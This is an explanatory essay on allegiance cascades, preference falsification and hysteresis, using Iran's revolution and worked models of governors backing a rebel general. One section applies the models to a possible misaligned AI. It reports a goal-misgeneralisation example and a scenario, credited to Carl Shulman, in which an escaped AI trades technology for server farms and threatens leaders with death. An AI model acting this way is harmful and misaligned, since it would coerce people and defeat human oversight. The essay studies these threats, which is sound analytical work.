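# When an expected winner falters: reversals of allegiance, and whether an early AI setback could turn its human allies back

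## What an allegiance cascade is, and what counts as a reversal

An allegiance cascade is a run of people changing sides in which each change makes the next one more likely. Such runs occur in revolutions, coups and civil wars, where most people have to pick a side before they can know who will win. For example, a clerk in a Tehran ministry faced this choice in the autumn of 1978. Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi still ruled Iran and had an army of 700,000 men, but crowds were marching against him in the name of Ruhollah Khomeini, an exiled cleric, and some government workers had gone on strike. If the clerk joined the strike and the Shah survived, the clerk could lose his job or his freedom. If he kept working and Khomeini won, the new rulers might punish him as a supporter of the Shah. Besides weighing his own opinion of the two men, he had to guess what the other clerks would do, while they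 were trying to guess what he would do.

Even well-informed people mostly failed to foresee the Shah's fall. The economist Timur Kuran collected their forecasts in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest. In December 1978, the month before the Shah left Iran, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out in April.

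For most of that time the Shah was the expected winner, meaning the side most onlookers currently believe will win, whatever its real strength. A setback is an event that lowers the expected winner's apparent chance of winning without destroying it. A reversal is a second cascade, in which people who had joined the expected winner leave it. Something like both cascades happened in Iran. Four years before the revolution, the Shah founded a new party, Rastakhiz, and most politically significant Iranians rushed to join. By the last months of his reign, many of his supporters were going over to Khomeini.

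### Why people back the side they expect to win

Some of the reasons are self-interested. A winner can give posts to its supporters. Kuran also lists camaraderie and a sense of importance among the smaller benefits of belonging to a large movement, and these grow as more people join. A winner can also punish those who opposed it. In Iran, it was clear that a victorious opposition would punish the government's supporters, and Kuran thinks this fear helped to bring more and more government workers out on strike as the opposition grew.

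People also treat other people's choices as evidence. Somebody who sees three cautious colleagues change sides may reasonably conclude that they have heard something. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on this kind of inference. Its examples include transplant patients who refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them, and John Kerry, whose early victories in the 2004 Democratic presidential primaries helped him win later ones. When people copy earlier choices and disregard their own evidence, they are in an information cascade. The whole group can then settle on a wrong answer, and a small amount of new information can change the group's choice.

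Not every cascade is that fragile. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, contrast information cascades, which a little public news can break, with cascades in which each person who joins adds to the pressure on the rest. Their own model, which concerns harmful conduct inside institutions, assumes that nobody who has joined ever goes back. That may be a fair simplification for their purpose, but it means the model can't help answer the most important question about setbacks, which is whether they lead people who have joined to leave.

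The model is useful for showing that people's average reluctance is a poor guide to whether a cascade will run. A person's threshold is the share of others who must act before that person acts too. Harris and Topaz compare two groups of ten people. In one group, the first person needs nobody else to have acted, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first person acts, then the second, and the cascade continues until all ten have acted. In the other group, five people need nobody and five need nine others. The first five act at once, but the rest never do because only five people have acted, so the cascade stops halfway. The average threshold is 4.5 people in both groups.

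Kuran combines reward, safety and private opinion in a single comparison. Let S be the share of people whom everyone expects to support the challenger. Let x be a person's private leaning, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the challenger). That person publicly backs the challenger when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F is what the person gains by being known as a supporter of the challenger, and f is what they gain by being known as a supporter of the government. Each rises with the number of people expected to be on that side. N is the value of integrity, which rises as a person's public stand gets closer to their private leaning. The comparison leaves out the benefit of living under one government or the other, because one clerk's choice has almost no effect on which one wins.

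Since S appears on both sides, a change in expectations can lead people to switch sides even if their opinions have not changed. In one of Kuran's worked examples, the government starts with unanimous public support and the tipping point is 20 per cent. If people come to expect that 15 per cent will back the challenger, fewer than 15 per cent find it worthwhile to do so, and expectations fall until support returns to zero. If they come to expect 25 per cent, more than 25 per cent join, and expectations rise until everyone backs the challenger.

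Expectations are not always self-fulfilling. In another of his examples, people expect 70 per cent to back the challenger but only 20 per cent do, because too few privately want the change and the rewards are too small. People then lower their expectations. How far expectations fulfil themselves therefore depends on what people privately want and on how much each side can reward or punish them.

### Public support and private loyalty

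Those private wants are hard to see because social or political pressure can lead people to publicly support a side they privately dislike, which Kuran called preference falsification. Many who joined Rastakhiz resented having to. Some high officials thought the lavish celebrations of the Persian monarchy's 2,500th anniversary were disgraceful or extravagant, but criticised them only among family and close friends. Several clerics who became prominent after the revolution had kept their criticism mild until just before it, and some had served in organisations linked to the Shah's government. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran stressed that hiding their preferences is hard on people, though how hard depends on the person and the setting.

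Because of this hidden dissent, the number of public supporters is a poor measure of loyalty. In two of Kuran's imaginary societies, everyone publicly supports the government. In one, people would have to believe that half the population had changed sides before a cascade could start, while in the other a fifth would be enough. Neither the government nor an observer who sees only public behaviour can tell the two societies apart.

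The missing information is, roughly, the mix of motives among the supporters. An opportunist backs a side because he expects it to win, while a committed supporter would back it even if it were losing. Real people fall between these types, and Kuran's integrity term allows for this. Those who privately preferred the Shah most strongly stayed with him longest, and some held out at great risk after he had fallen.

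A side that has just won by a cascade has the same problem. The crowds who marched against the Shah included people who had done well under him and had much to lose from clerical rule. Kuran argues that revolutionary governments turn on their own followers partly because the new leaders, having watched the old regime's support vanish, suspect that theirs could too. He measures the danger by subtracting the jump in expectations needed to set off a cascade from the swing in support it would produce, then dividing by the largest swing possible. In the society with a tipping point of 20 per cent, the result is (1 − 0.2)/1, or 0.8. A society in which no cascade can start scores zero. The same formula applies to a counter-revolution, with the new rulers' support as the starting point.

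On this view, every allegiance cascade leaves some potential for a reversal, but that potential may be small. The leftist Mojahedin party began almost at once to organise strikes and demonstrations against Iran's new Islamic government, hoping to stir up a second uprising, but failed to bring the government down.

### What supporters can do after a setback

A supporter whose side has just stumbled has more choices than loyalty or betrayal.

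- He can stay. Committed supporters stay out of conviction. An opportunist may stay too, if he expects a recovery or if his exit cost is high. Exit cost is what a supporter loses by leaving, including punishment by the side he leaves and distrust from the side he rejoins.
- He can hedge, which means complying outwardly while keeping open, or secretly negotiating, a place on the other side. The Tehran clerk who still comes to the office every morning but passes its papers to the strikers is hedging.
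- He can stop obeying without fighting for anybody else. In Petrograd in February 1917, as Kuran tells it, the Tsar's regiments melted away when their commanders called on them to control the crowds. The dynasty fell within four days.
- He can join the other side, and bring it his weapons, his knowledge or his name.

People leave a side when they stop obeying it or join the other side. Hedging doesn't count as leaving, because a hedger still carries out orders and can return to full support if his side recovers. One general's defection isn't a reversal unless it leads others to leave. The difference between ceasing to obey and joining the other side matters because a ruler can fall without his opponents gaining a single active recruit. Kuran's model can't represent this difference because, to keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that everyone publicly backs either the government or the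 opposition. The model therefore has no category for a soldier who goes home.

Which response people choose depends partly on what they know about each other. A defeat that each officer hears of in private may change nothing, because each assumes that the others are still loyal. A defeat in front of the whole army is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on. The outcome can also depend on the order of past events as well as on present conditions, which theorists call path dependence. A related possibility is hysteresis, a gap between the strength at which a side sets off a cascade of support and the lower strength at which that cascade reverses. Where the gap is wide, a side can fall well below the strength that first attracted its supporters and still keep them.

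Accounts written afterwards tend not to distinguish these responses, because people have good reason to redescribe what they did once a contest is over. Kuran observes that after a revolution it is prudent to exaggerate one's part in it, and that many people backdate their loss of faith in the old order. Those who served the fallen regime have a strong incentive to say that they did so only to avoid reprisals. Even after ordinary elections, when the answer has little consequence for the person giving it, more people claim to have voted for the winner than did. So someone who dealt with both sides can later claim to have been a secret ally of the victors, and someone who stayed at home out of caution can claim to have refused on principle.

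Historians can also distort the record. In psychological experiments, people who know how something turned out overestimate what they or anyone else could have foreseen, and training reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. Historians also overlook cases in which nothing happened. Some writers trace Iran's revolution to the fall in its oil revenues after 1975. Kuran complains that they pay little attention to Turkey, Brazil and India, where certain groups suffered severely from the economic shocks of the same decade but no revolution followed. The same bias probably affects accounts of setbacks, since a defeat after which nobody changed sides makes a less interesting story.

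Kuran's own evidence has this problem. His evidence that Rastakhiz members resented their membership comes from accounts given after the revolution, when it was wise to say so, and he concedes the difficulty in a note. It is therefore uncertain how much preference falsification there was in the Shah's Iran, though it is hard to believe there was little. Records made at the time are a better guide. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote his history of the French Revolution almost entirely from documents that predated it, such as the minutes of provincial assemblies and confidential government files. He found that Frenchmen of all backgrounds had later tried to hide what they used to think.

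### The question about AI

The same choice could one day arise with an AI system on one side. An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject, which need not involve malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a harmless example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin. The worry is that a far more capable system could have a mistaken aim of this kind and act to stop people from correcting it.

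Such a system might look for human help, as Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. An AI that had escaped its developers' control could offer advanced technology to countries that lag behind the leading powers, in return for server farms and workers to build robots. It could also threaten individual leaders with death. Discontented groups might ally with it, much as the Aztecs' enemies allied with a small Spanish force. Patel hoped that no government would be foolish enough to accept such a bargain. Shulman replied that each government would have to consider that if it refused, another might accept. He added that an AI able to make its allies much stronger would need fewer of them.

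Other motives are possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some people might direct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, or because they think less human control would be good. Others might want to lift restrictions on AI systems for ethical reasons, as people form stronger emotional attachments to them. It is very uncertain how common these motives are. People with these motives would resemble committed supporters, since their motives don't depend on the AI's chances of winning. Opportunists are the ones a setback might move. If some of them knowingly helped a misaligned AI because they expected it to win, would they come back after it publicly failed at something important?

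No such contest has happened. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of dangerous traits such as strategic deception and rated the case for a loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not estimate how likely a loss of control is. The systems covered date from mid-2025 or earlier and are no longer the most advanced. By August 2026 there was more evidence that AI systems can undermine human control, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) they were still not capable enough to escape it.

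This research concerns what AI systems can do and tend to do. The evidence about people who might side with them is only indirect. It comes from formal models, laboratory experiments, and conflicts in which both sides were human. Applying this evidence to an AI requires assuming that people would judge the AI's prospects, promises and threats much as they judge those of a general or a king.

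## Why one piece of bad news can break a cascade of belief

When people choose sides one after another, later choosers learn something from earlier ones, but often far less than you would expect from how many have already chosen. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced what became the standard model of this kind of learning. The model is meant to explain why whole populations settle on one way of behaving, and why they sometimes abandon it for what looks like a trivial reason. In the model, both happen because a group usually settles before it has learned very much.

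### How the model works

Suppose a rebel general is marching on a capital, and the provincial governors must each in turn declare for him or refuse. He is either strong and will win, or weak and will lose, and at the outset the two are equally likely. Each governor wants to join a winner and refuse a loser. Each has one private report on whether the general is strong, which is right with probability p, where p is more than one half. Errors in the reports are independent. The governors can see what earlier governors did, but not what reports they had.

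The first governor follows his report, so everyone can infer whether it was favourable. The second combines his own report with the first governor's. He acts on them if they agree, but if they conflict, they cancel out and he needs a way to break the tie. In the 1992 paper he tosses a coin. Bikhchandani and colleagues, in a revised version of their later survey, have him follow his own report instead. His choice then always reveals his report, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

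Suppose the first two governors both joined. The third knows of two favourable reports. Even if his own is unfavourable, the evidence is two to one for the general, so he joins whatever his report. He is in an information cascade. The fourth governor realises that the third would have joined anyway, so he learns nothing from the third's choice. He faces the same decision and joins too, as does everyone after him. If the first two governors had both refused, everyone after them would have refused as well. If one had joined and the other refused, their reports would have cancelled out, leaving the third in the same position as the first.

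A cascade therefore starts once one side is two reports ahead. Lecture notes with nearly the same title as the paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, compare this to deuce in tennis, where the game ends once somebody leads by two. Cascades usually start quickly. In the 1992 version, even if the reports are hardly better than guesses, the chance that ten people choose without starting a cascade is below 0.1 per cent. The order of the reports also matters. Two favourable reports followed by two unfavourable ones lead everyone to join, while the same four in reverse order lead everyone to refuse.

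### A defeat in numbers

If each report is right 70 per cent of the time, a favourable one is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely when the general is strong as when he is weak. It therefore multiplies the odds that he will win by 7/3, and an unfavourable report divides them by 7/3. The odds start at 1 to 1. After two governors have joined, they are 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.845. A third governor with an unfavourable report puts the odds at 7 to 3, a probability of 0.70, and still joins. Public belief, meaning the belief of an onlooker who has seen every choice but has no report of his own, stays at about 0.845 however many more governors join.

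Then the general loses a battle, and everyone hears of it. Suppose this news is exactly as reliable as one private report, so that a weak general suffers such a defeat 70 per cent of the time and a strong one 30 per cent. Public belief that he is strong falls to 0.70. If the next governor has a favourable report, his belief returns to 0.845 and he joins. If he has an unfavourable one, his belief falls to 0.50, and he follows his report and refuses. His choice depends on his private evidence again, so the others can learn from it.

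In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a cascade fragile, meaning that public news of the same quality as one person's private evidence would, with some positive probability, make the next person's choice depend on his own evidence. They compare a society in a cascade to a car in an action film resting on the edge of a cliff. The comparison is slightly misleading, because a little news can interrupt a fragile cascade, but the definition leaves open what happens next. In the example, most people would still bet on the general after his defeat.

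What happens next is a random walk. Call the number of publicly known favourable signals minus the number of unfavourable ones the lead. It was 2, and the defeat cut it to 1. Each further choice moves it up or down by one. At +2 everyone joins again, and at −2 everyone refuses, which is a full reversal of opinion. Let a, b and c be the chances of reaching −2 before +2 from leads of 1, 0 and −1. If the general is truly weak, each new report is unfavourable with probability 0.7, so

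a = 0.7b

b = 0.3a + 0.7c

c = 0.3b + 0.7.

The equation for a has only one term because a favourable report at a lead of 1 restores the cascade, and no reversal follows. Substituting for a and c in the middle equation gives b = 0.42b + 0.49, so b = 0.49/0.58 = 0.845, and a = 0.7 × 0.845 = 0.59. If the general is truly strong, 0.3 and 0.7 swap. Then b = 0.09/0.58 = 0.155, and a = 0.3 × 0.155, or about 0.05.

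The same equations show what several defeats in quick succession would do.

| Defeats before anyone else chooses | Public belief that the general will win | Chance of full reversal if he is weak | Chance of full reversal if he is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |

A single defeat is about thirteen times as likely to turn opinion against a weak general (a chance of about 0.59) as against a strong one (about 0.05). An onlooker who still thinks after the defeat that the general is 70 per cent likely to be strong should put the chance of a full reversal at 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.59, or about 0.21. So even in a model famous for showing how fragile cascades are, the original cascade resumes about four times in five after a setback of this size. The cascade resumes or reverses quickly, after an average of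 two further choices if the general is strong and between three and four if he is weak.

### What a long queue is worth

Three thousand governors have joined, but their choices contain only two reports' worth of evidence. Nobody has acted on the other 2,998 reports. If the general is weak, about 70 per cent of the governors after the second joined despite an unfavourable report. A setback matters because people start using this kind of private evidence again. The next few choices are likely to confirm the bad news if most people privately see weakness, but if most see strength, the next few governors will probably join and the cascade will start again.

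Under the 1992 paper's coin-toss rule, the queue is even weaker evidence, because the second governor may have joined on a coin toss. Public belief then stops at about 0.75, and news that is right only slightly more than 57 per cent of the time is enough to make private evidence matter again. The paper's best-known result is that public news weaker than a single person's evidence can break a cascade that millions have joined. Turning everyone at once takes much stronger news. Under the simpler rule, the news would have to outweigh three private reports, which means being right more than about 93 per cent of the time.

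Repeated news helps people get the answer right. In a simulation with reports that are right 75 per cent of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues found that 81 per cent of cascades were correct after 1,000 people had chosen with no public news. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raised this to 86 per cent, and ten raised it to 98 per cent. A strong contender should therefore survive a long, mixed public record better than a weak one, although a run of bad luck early can still lose him his supporters.

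The 1992 paper also mentions a case in which people went back to their earlier choice. Among 84 growers in a New Mexico village, the share planting a new hybrid corn rose from none in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later the share was 3 per cent, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. This fits the idea that bad news breaks a cascade when it agrees with what people see for themselves, though the growers were learning from eating the corn as well as from one another. A grower could also easily change his mind every spring, which is rarely true of someone who has joined a rebellion.

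How bad a setback looks depends on what people expected. If a strong general would have lost a particular battle as often as a weak one, the defeat is no evidence about his strength and should not change public belief. An apparent success can also count as a setback if people expected more. Bikhchandani and colleagues review the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's model of the 1989–91 Leipzig protests against East Germany's communist government. In her model, a small protest can set off a much larger one if it is bigger than people expected, while a large protest that falls modestly short of expectations can cause the movement to collapse.

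Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed may be enough to break a cascade. In another example from the 1992 paper, private evidence is right 90 per cent of the time, and after 100 people have chosen there is one chance in ten that the truth is drawn afresh. A fresh draw gives the same answer half the time, so the truth changes only 5 per cent of the time, but behaviour reverses more than 9 per cent of the time. The paper offers this as an explanation of fads. But the effect depends heavily on the numbers chosen. In the governors' case, the chance of a fresh draw would have to reach 42 per cent before a governor with an unfavourable report would refuse, so vague doubts about whether the general is still as strong as he was would not be enough.

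### Where the assumptions fail

The model's most serious limitation for studying reversals of allegiance is that everyone chooses only once. In the example's "full reversal", later governors refuse to join, but those who have already joined stay on the general's side because the model gives them no way to leave.

Suppose instead that all three thousand could reconsider at the same time after the defeat and leave without penalty. Those with unfavourable reports would think the odds were even and, by the same rule for ties, would leave. That would be about 70 per cent of the three thousand if the general is weak and 30 per cent if he is strong, a difference so clear that everyone would know the truth by the next day. One modest defeat would then ruin nearly every weak general and hardly any strong ones. Research on people who choose repeatedly gives some support to this optimistic picture,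 but the outcome depends on who watches whom. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, people in very large networks end up making the right choice if no one is watched much more closely than anyone else. If everybody watches a small elite that does not watch them back, the whole population can settle on the elite's mistake.

The governors must choose when their turn comes, but people can often wait. In one model that the survey covers, everyone holds back until the person with the best information acts, and then everyone else copies him at once, so the cascade is sudden and rests on one person's evidence. In other models, people wait too long because each hopes to learn from the rest. If the governors could wait too, one who knew after a defeat that he would soon learn something from his neighbours' choices would have a reason to let them go first. If they all thought this way, there might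 be a long pause in which nobody joined or refused.

Cascades also depend on which choices people can see. In one of the models in the survey, a cascade of refusal can't start if people see who has joined but not who has refused, and don't know how many people chose before them. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models people who see only the last few choices and so can't tell how long a run of joiners has lasted. Some of them know whether joining is a good idea, some would join regardless, and the rest have to decide whether to copy. Copying can make a run more informative. It makes runs longer, so the few choices a newcomer sees are more likely to be the end of a long run containing several informed decisions.

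This qualifies the lesson about long queues, but perhaps not by much. In one example, half the people would join regardless, one person in five knows the truth, and newcomers see three earlier choices. By Antić and Pei's formula, three joiners in a row are 1.73 times as likely when joining is a good idea if the uninformed never copy, and 2.4 times as likely if they always do. The higher figure is about as strong as the evidence the governors got from a single report. A refusal becomes very informative, because if the uninformed always copy a full run, a run never ends when joining is a good idea. A newcomer who sees even one refusal can then be sure that joining is a bad idea.

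One person's defection can have a similar effect when some people have much better evidence than others. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) uses a result known as the overturning principle, by which public belief always favors the latest choice. Observers can infer that anyone who breaks with a long run of joiners had evidence strong enough to outweigh the whole run. The desertion of the general's own chief of staff may therefore harm him more than a lost battle. This can't happen in the governors' model because all their reports are equally good.

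Whether a mistaken cascade can last forever also depends on how strong private evidence can be. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, explains that with two possible truths and a limited number of options, people eventually choose correctly if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, and may settle on a mistake if it can't. The result is less clear-cut with three possible truths. In one of Chen's examples, people who start out confident enough in one option stay with it whatever they privately learn, but from almost any other starting belief they eventually discover the truth. In such a case, a setback that pushed public belief below that level of confidence could start a long period of learning, whereas in the governors' case it leads to another cascade within a few moves.

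All of this assumes that people correctly judge how much others are copying. A governor who didn't realise that others were copying would treat twenty joiners as twenty favourable reports. It would take nineteen defeats, rather than one, before he gave any weight to an unfavourable report of his own. In models built on this error, confidence keeps growing as the queue lengthens, even when the queue is wrong. People who overestimate how much others copy give too little weight to the queue, and in one model their opinions swing back and forth forever. How easily real cascades break depends a good deal on how people actually judge copying, and the best evidence on that comes from laboratory experiments.

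Finally, the governors in this example gain nothing from joining the majority, and nobody punishes them for staying out. The general's strength is also fixed in advance, but real governors bring troops, so a long queue of them may be a reason to expect victory even if nobody in it knew anything. In the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish learning from social pressure, as Harris and Topaz do, and cite Kuran's work for the more robust conformity that pressure produces. In their 1992 paper, they add that a bandwagon under such pressures gets sturdier the longer it lasts, and that most real cases mix these pressures with learning.

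The survey adds to the model a bonus for choosing the more popular side, which grows with that side's lead in numbers. If the bonus for joining is one hundredth of the value of choosing correctly for each person by which joiners outnumber refusers, with an equal penalty for refusing, the second governor copies the first whatever his own report. Everyone's choice then depends on the first governor's report, so public belief never rises above 0.70, and a single defeat lowers it to 0.50. But once joiners outnumber refusers by more than fifty, even a governor who is certain that the general will lose does better by joining him.

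## Why supporters may stay after the reason for joining has gone

If the governors bring the rebel general soldiers, money and fortresses, he is stronger after they join than he was while they were deciding. A defeat that would have kept them from joining may then be too small to make them leave, an effect called hysteresis.

### A worked example

Let s be the general's own strength, meaning the chance that he would win with no governors behind him. Let n be the share of governors who have joined him. His chance of winning is

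P = s + 0.3n.

Full support therefore adds 30 percentage points to his chances. A governor gets 1 for ending up on the winning side and 0 for ending up on the losing side. The governors are all alike, and no single one has a noticeable effect on P. A governor can expect P from siding with the general and 1 − P from siding with the government.

Suppose that governors lose nothing by changing sides. Joining is then the better choice when P is greater than 1 − P, or above 0.5. While nobody has joined, P equals s, so no governor joins until s passes 0.5. The first to join raise P, which gives the rest a stronger reason to follow, and once all have joined, P has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. If the general later weakens, the governors leave when P drops below 0.5. But P is now s + 0.3, so s has to fall below 0.2 before they leave. When s is between 0.2 and 0.5, governors who have already joined therefore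 stay with him, even though none would join at that strength if nobody had joined yet.

Now suppose that changing sides in either direction carries a penalty of 0.2. Joining is worthwhile when P − 0.2 > 1 − P, so P must exceed 0.6, and the governors wait until s passes 0.6. Leaving is worthwhile when 1 − P − 0.2 > P, so P must be below 0.4. Once all the governors have joined, P is s + 0.3, so s must fall below 0.1 before they leave.

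Finally, if the general imposes a penalty of 0.2 on anyone who leaves him, this raises a leaver's total loss to 0.4. Leaving is then better than staying only when 1 − P − 0.4 > P, which means P must be below 0.3. P could be that low only if s were below zero, which is impossible.

| Conditions | Governors join when s rises above | Governors leave when s falls below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free switching | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
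| Switching costs 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Switching costs 0.2, and leavers pay a further 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The gap equals the strength that followers add, plus the loss from switching, plus half the penalty for leaving. With the penalty in place, the governors stay with a general who has no strength of his own left and only a 30% chance of winning.

They do so only while each expects the rest to stay. If a governor expects everyone else to leave, he puts the general's chances at s alone, and leaving is better for him when 1 − s − 0.4 > s, or s is below 0.3. So at any strength between 0 and 0.3, the governors could all stay or all leave, depending on what they expect of one another. Below 0.15, they would be better off if they all left. At a strength of 0.05, for example, each gets 0.35 if all stay and 0.55 if all leave, but a governor who leaves alone gets 0.25. A public defeat might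 lead each governor to expect the others to leave, and the general has good reason to stop them from talking to one another.

The governors in this example also join without thinking about how hard it will be to leave. A more careful governor would want better odds before joining a general known for punishing those who leave. The penalty that keeps supporters from leaving may therefore reduce the number who join.

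### What makes leaving expensive

*Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* (2026) models people who cling to an inherited way of acting and attributes the difficulty of changing to cognitive dissonance, transaction costs, psychological attachment and institutional friction. A governor who leaves the side he joined has to admit a mistake and find new protection for his family, and the government may never trust him again.

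*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) examines how large the cost of leaving a climate coalition must be to keep countries in it. In its example, when leaving had no cost, every sequence of moves ended with only two countries cooperating. The full coalition held once the cost was at least as large as the most any country could gain by leaving while the others stayed. A leader who wants to keep everybody therefore has to make the penalty large enough to deter the least attached supporter. If he sets it for the average one, he will lose some, and their departure leaves the others worse off.

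Supporters also compare how secure they are on each side. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) models a ruler who grants favours to keep his inner circle loyal. If its members' places are safe under him but would be uncertain after a coup, he can grant fewer favours. If their places are just as uncertain under him, he has to grant more. This suggests that a leader who looks for scapegoats after a defeat leaves all his lieutenants with less to lose by defecting, including those he never meant to sack.

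The worked example assumes that the general can punish leavers whatever happens, but he probably can't if he loses. If the penalty of 0.2 falls on them only when he wins, its expected size is 0.2P, and leaving pays when

1 − P − 0.2 − 0.2P > P.

Supporters would then leave when P falls to about 0.36, or s to about 0.06, whereas a penalty sure to be carried out would keep them until s reached zero. To keep everyone until his strength reached zero, the general would have to threaten a penalty of about 0.67, more than three times as large. His threats lose force as he weakens, unless he can carry them out at once or holds hostages.

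### Fear of a purge

People may also fear that the winner, whoever it is, will punish everyone on the losing side. Unlike a penalty for leaving, this fear makes people readier to switch sides. Suppose switching costs 0.2, there is no special penalty for leavers, and the winner takes a further 1 from everybody on the other side. That doubles the difference between winning and losing to 2, so the switching cost matters half as much. The governors therefore join sooner, at a strength of 0.55 instead of 0.6, and leave sooner, at 0.15 instead of 0.1.

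In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) finds a similar haste in a model of coups. Because the winners purge the losers, undecided people who might otherwise have let others take the risks hurry to commit themselves. A reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters, up to a point. Purging also harms those who do it, and a junta that people fear too much is not worth joining. In the extreme case, nobody attempts a coup, because terror has left the state worthless to whoever captures it.

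A variant of the worked example shows how both effects can occur. Make switching free again, let W be the value of being on the general's side if he wins, and let v be what he would take from those who stayed out. Joining pays when PW > 1 − P − Pv, which rearranges to

P > 1/(1 + W + v).

With a prize of 1 and no purge, a governor joins when the general's chance of winning passes 0.5. The threat of a purge that would take 0.5 from governors who stay out lowers this threshold to 0.4. But if the purge would also destroy 0.6 of the prize, the threshold rises to about 0.53, and the general would do better to make no threat. In this version, a threat helps him as long as the purge would take more from outsiders than from his own supporters.

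Capozza also argues that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them. This fits the logic of exit costs, since punishing loyal and disloyal people alike gives nobody a reason to stay loyal. In Capozza's model, arms, command and closeness to the centre of power decide a coup, and numbers alone add nothing, but the worked example gives every governor equal weight. If a few commanders supply most of the 30 points, the general's hold on them matters far more than his hold on everyone else.

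### When supporters differ

So far the governors have all been alike, which exaggerates the gap. If switching is free again but some governors like the general more than others do, each has a different break-even chance, the value of P at which he would change sides. If these chances range evenly from 0.45 to 0.55, the keenest governor joins when s reaches 0.45, and the rest follow immediately. As s falls, the most reluctant governor leaves when s + 0.3 drops below 0.55, which happens at s = 0.25, and again the rest follow. The gap is therefore 0.2 instead of 0.3. It is always 0.3 minus the width of the range, so it disappears once the range is at least 0.3 wide.

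With a range from 0.25 to 0.75, the general wins the governors over gradually as his strength rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and loses them along the same path as it falls. If he slips from 0.45 to 0.40, a quarter of them leave, and they come back if he recovers. The governors still magnify each other's reactions. If their support added nothing to his chances, the same slip would move only a tenth of them.

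Boudourides (2026) proves the general rule in *Collective Hysteresis and Multistability in Threshold Networks*, building on a model of the dawn chorus in which each bird starts to sing partly because others are singing. A population of this kind has a single resting point, and therefore no hysteresis, if the strength of the feedback multiplied by the peak density of people's thresholds is less than 1. In the governors' case, the feedback is 0.3 and the density is 1 divided by the width of the range, so the product is below 1 when the width is above 0.3, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Because the rule depends on the peak density, a few people with unusually high or low thresholds won't remove the gap if most people are bunched in the middle.

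Magnets show the same pattern, which physicists call hysteresis. In *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, Bouchaud (2013) adapts a model of magnetism to people who each weigh a private leaning, the public news and the average choice of everyone else. If imitation is weak, opinion moves smoothly with the news. Hysteresis appears only when imitation exceeds a critical strength, which is proportional to how much people's private leanings differ. In one of his examples, trust in financial markets, imitation above that strength keeps trust high after the news has turned bad. Trust then collapses all at once and doesn't return until the news is much better than it was at the moment of collapse.

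Hysteresis therefore helps a leader keep his followers but makes it harder to win them back once they have left. In the worked example with a switching cost of 0.2 and no further penalty, a general who falls just below 0.1 must rise to 0.6 to get his governors back. Supporters who are all alike are hard to dislodge but leave together, while a mixed group starts losing members earlier but is easier to rebuild.

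Supporters can still be slow to leave even when the following is mixed. If the governors range widely, from 0.25 to 0.75, and the switching cost is again 0.2, the last governor joins when the general's strength reaches 0.55, and the least attached leaves only when it falls below 0.35. The feedback no longer creates a gap, but each governor is still reluctant to switch. Once a general had just won over everyone, his strength could fall by 0.2 before he lost any supporters.

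### Leaving in groups

Supporters rarely watch everybody equally. Boudourides shows that if each of several groups could settle at either high or low activity on its own, and the links between them are weak enough, every combination of high and low groups is stable. Ten loosely connected provinces could therefore settle into any of at least 1,024 patterns of loyalty and defection. Supporters in some provinces could then defect while those in neighbouring provinces stay loyal.

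Small groups may also change sides more easily. In the version of Bouchaud's model where everyone has the same leaning and people sometimes act at random, the time a population needs to escape a bad state by chance grows exponentially with the number of people who influence one another. Bouchaud suggests starting a change in a few places and letting it spread. Somebody hoping to reverse a cascade would therefore concentrate on one garrison or ministry, which might change sides even if the whole army would not.

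Whether the members of a group leave together or one at a time depends on how much they need each other. Abbring and Yu (2026), in *Interdependent Hitting Times*, consider two large stores in a declining shopping mall, each of which draws customers for the other. If the stores differ enough, the weaker closes first and the stronger carries on until business falls further. If they depend heavily on each other, neither would carry on alone, so both close at the same time. This could happen at any level of business within a certain range, depending on what each store expects the other to do, and even an observer who knew everything about both stores could predict only the range.

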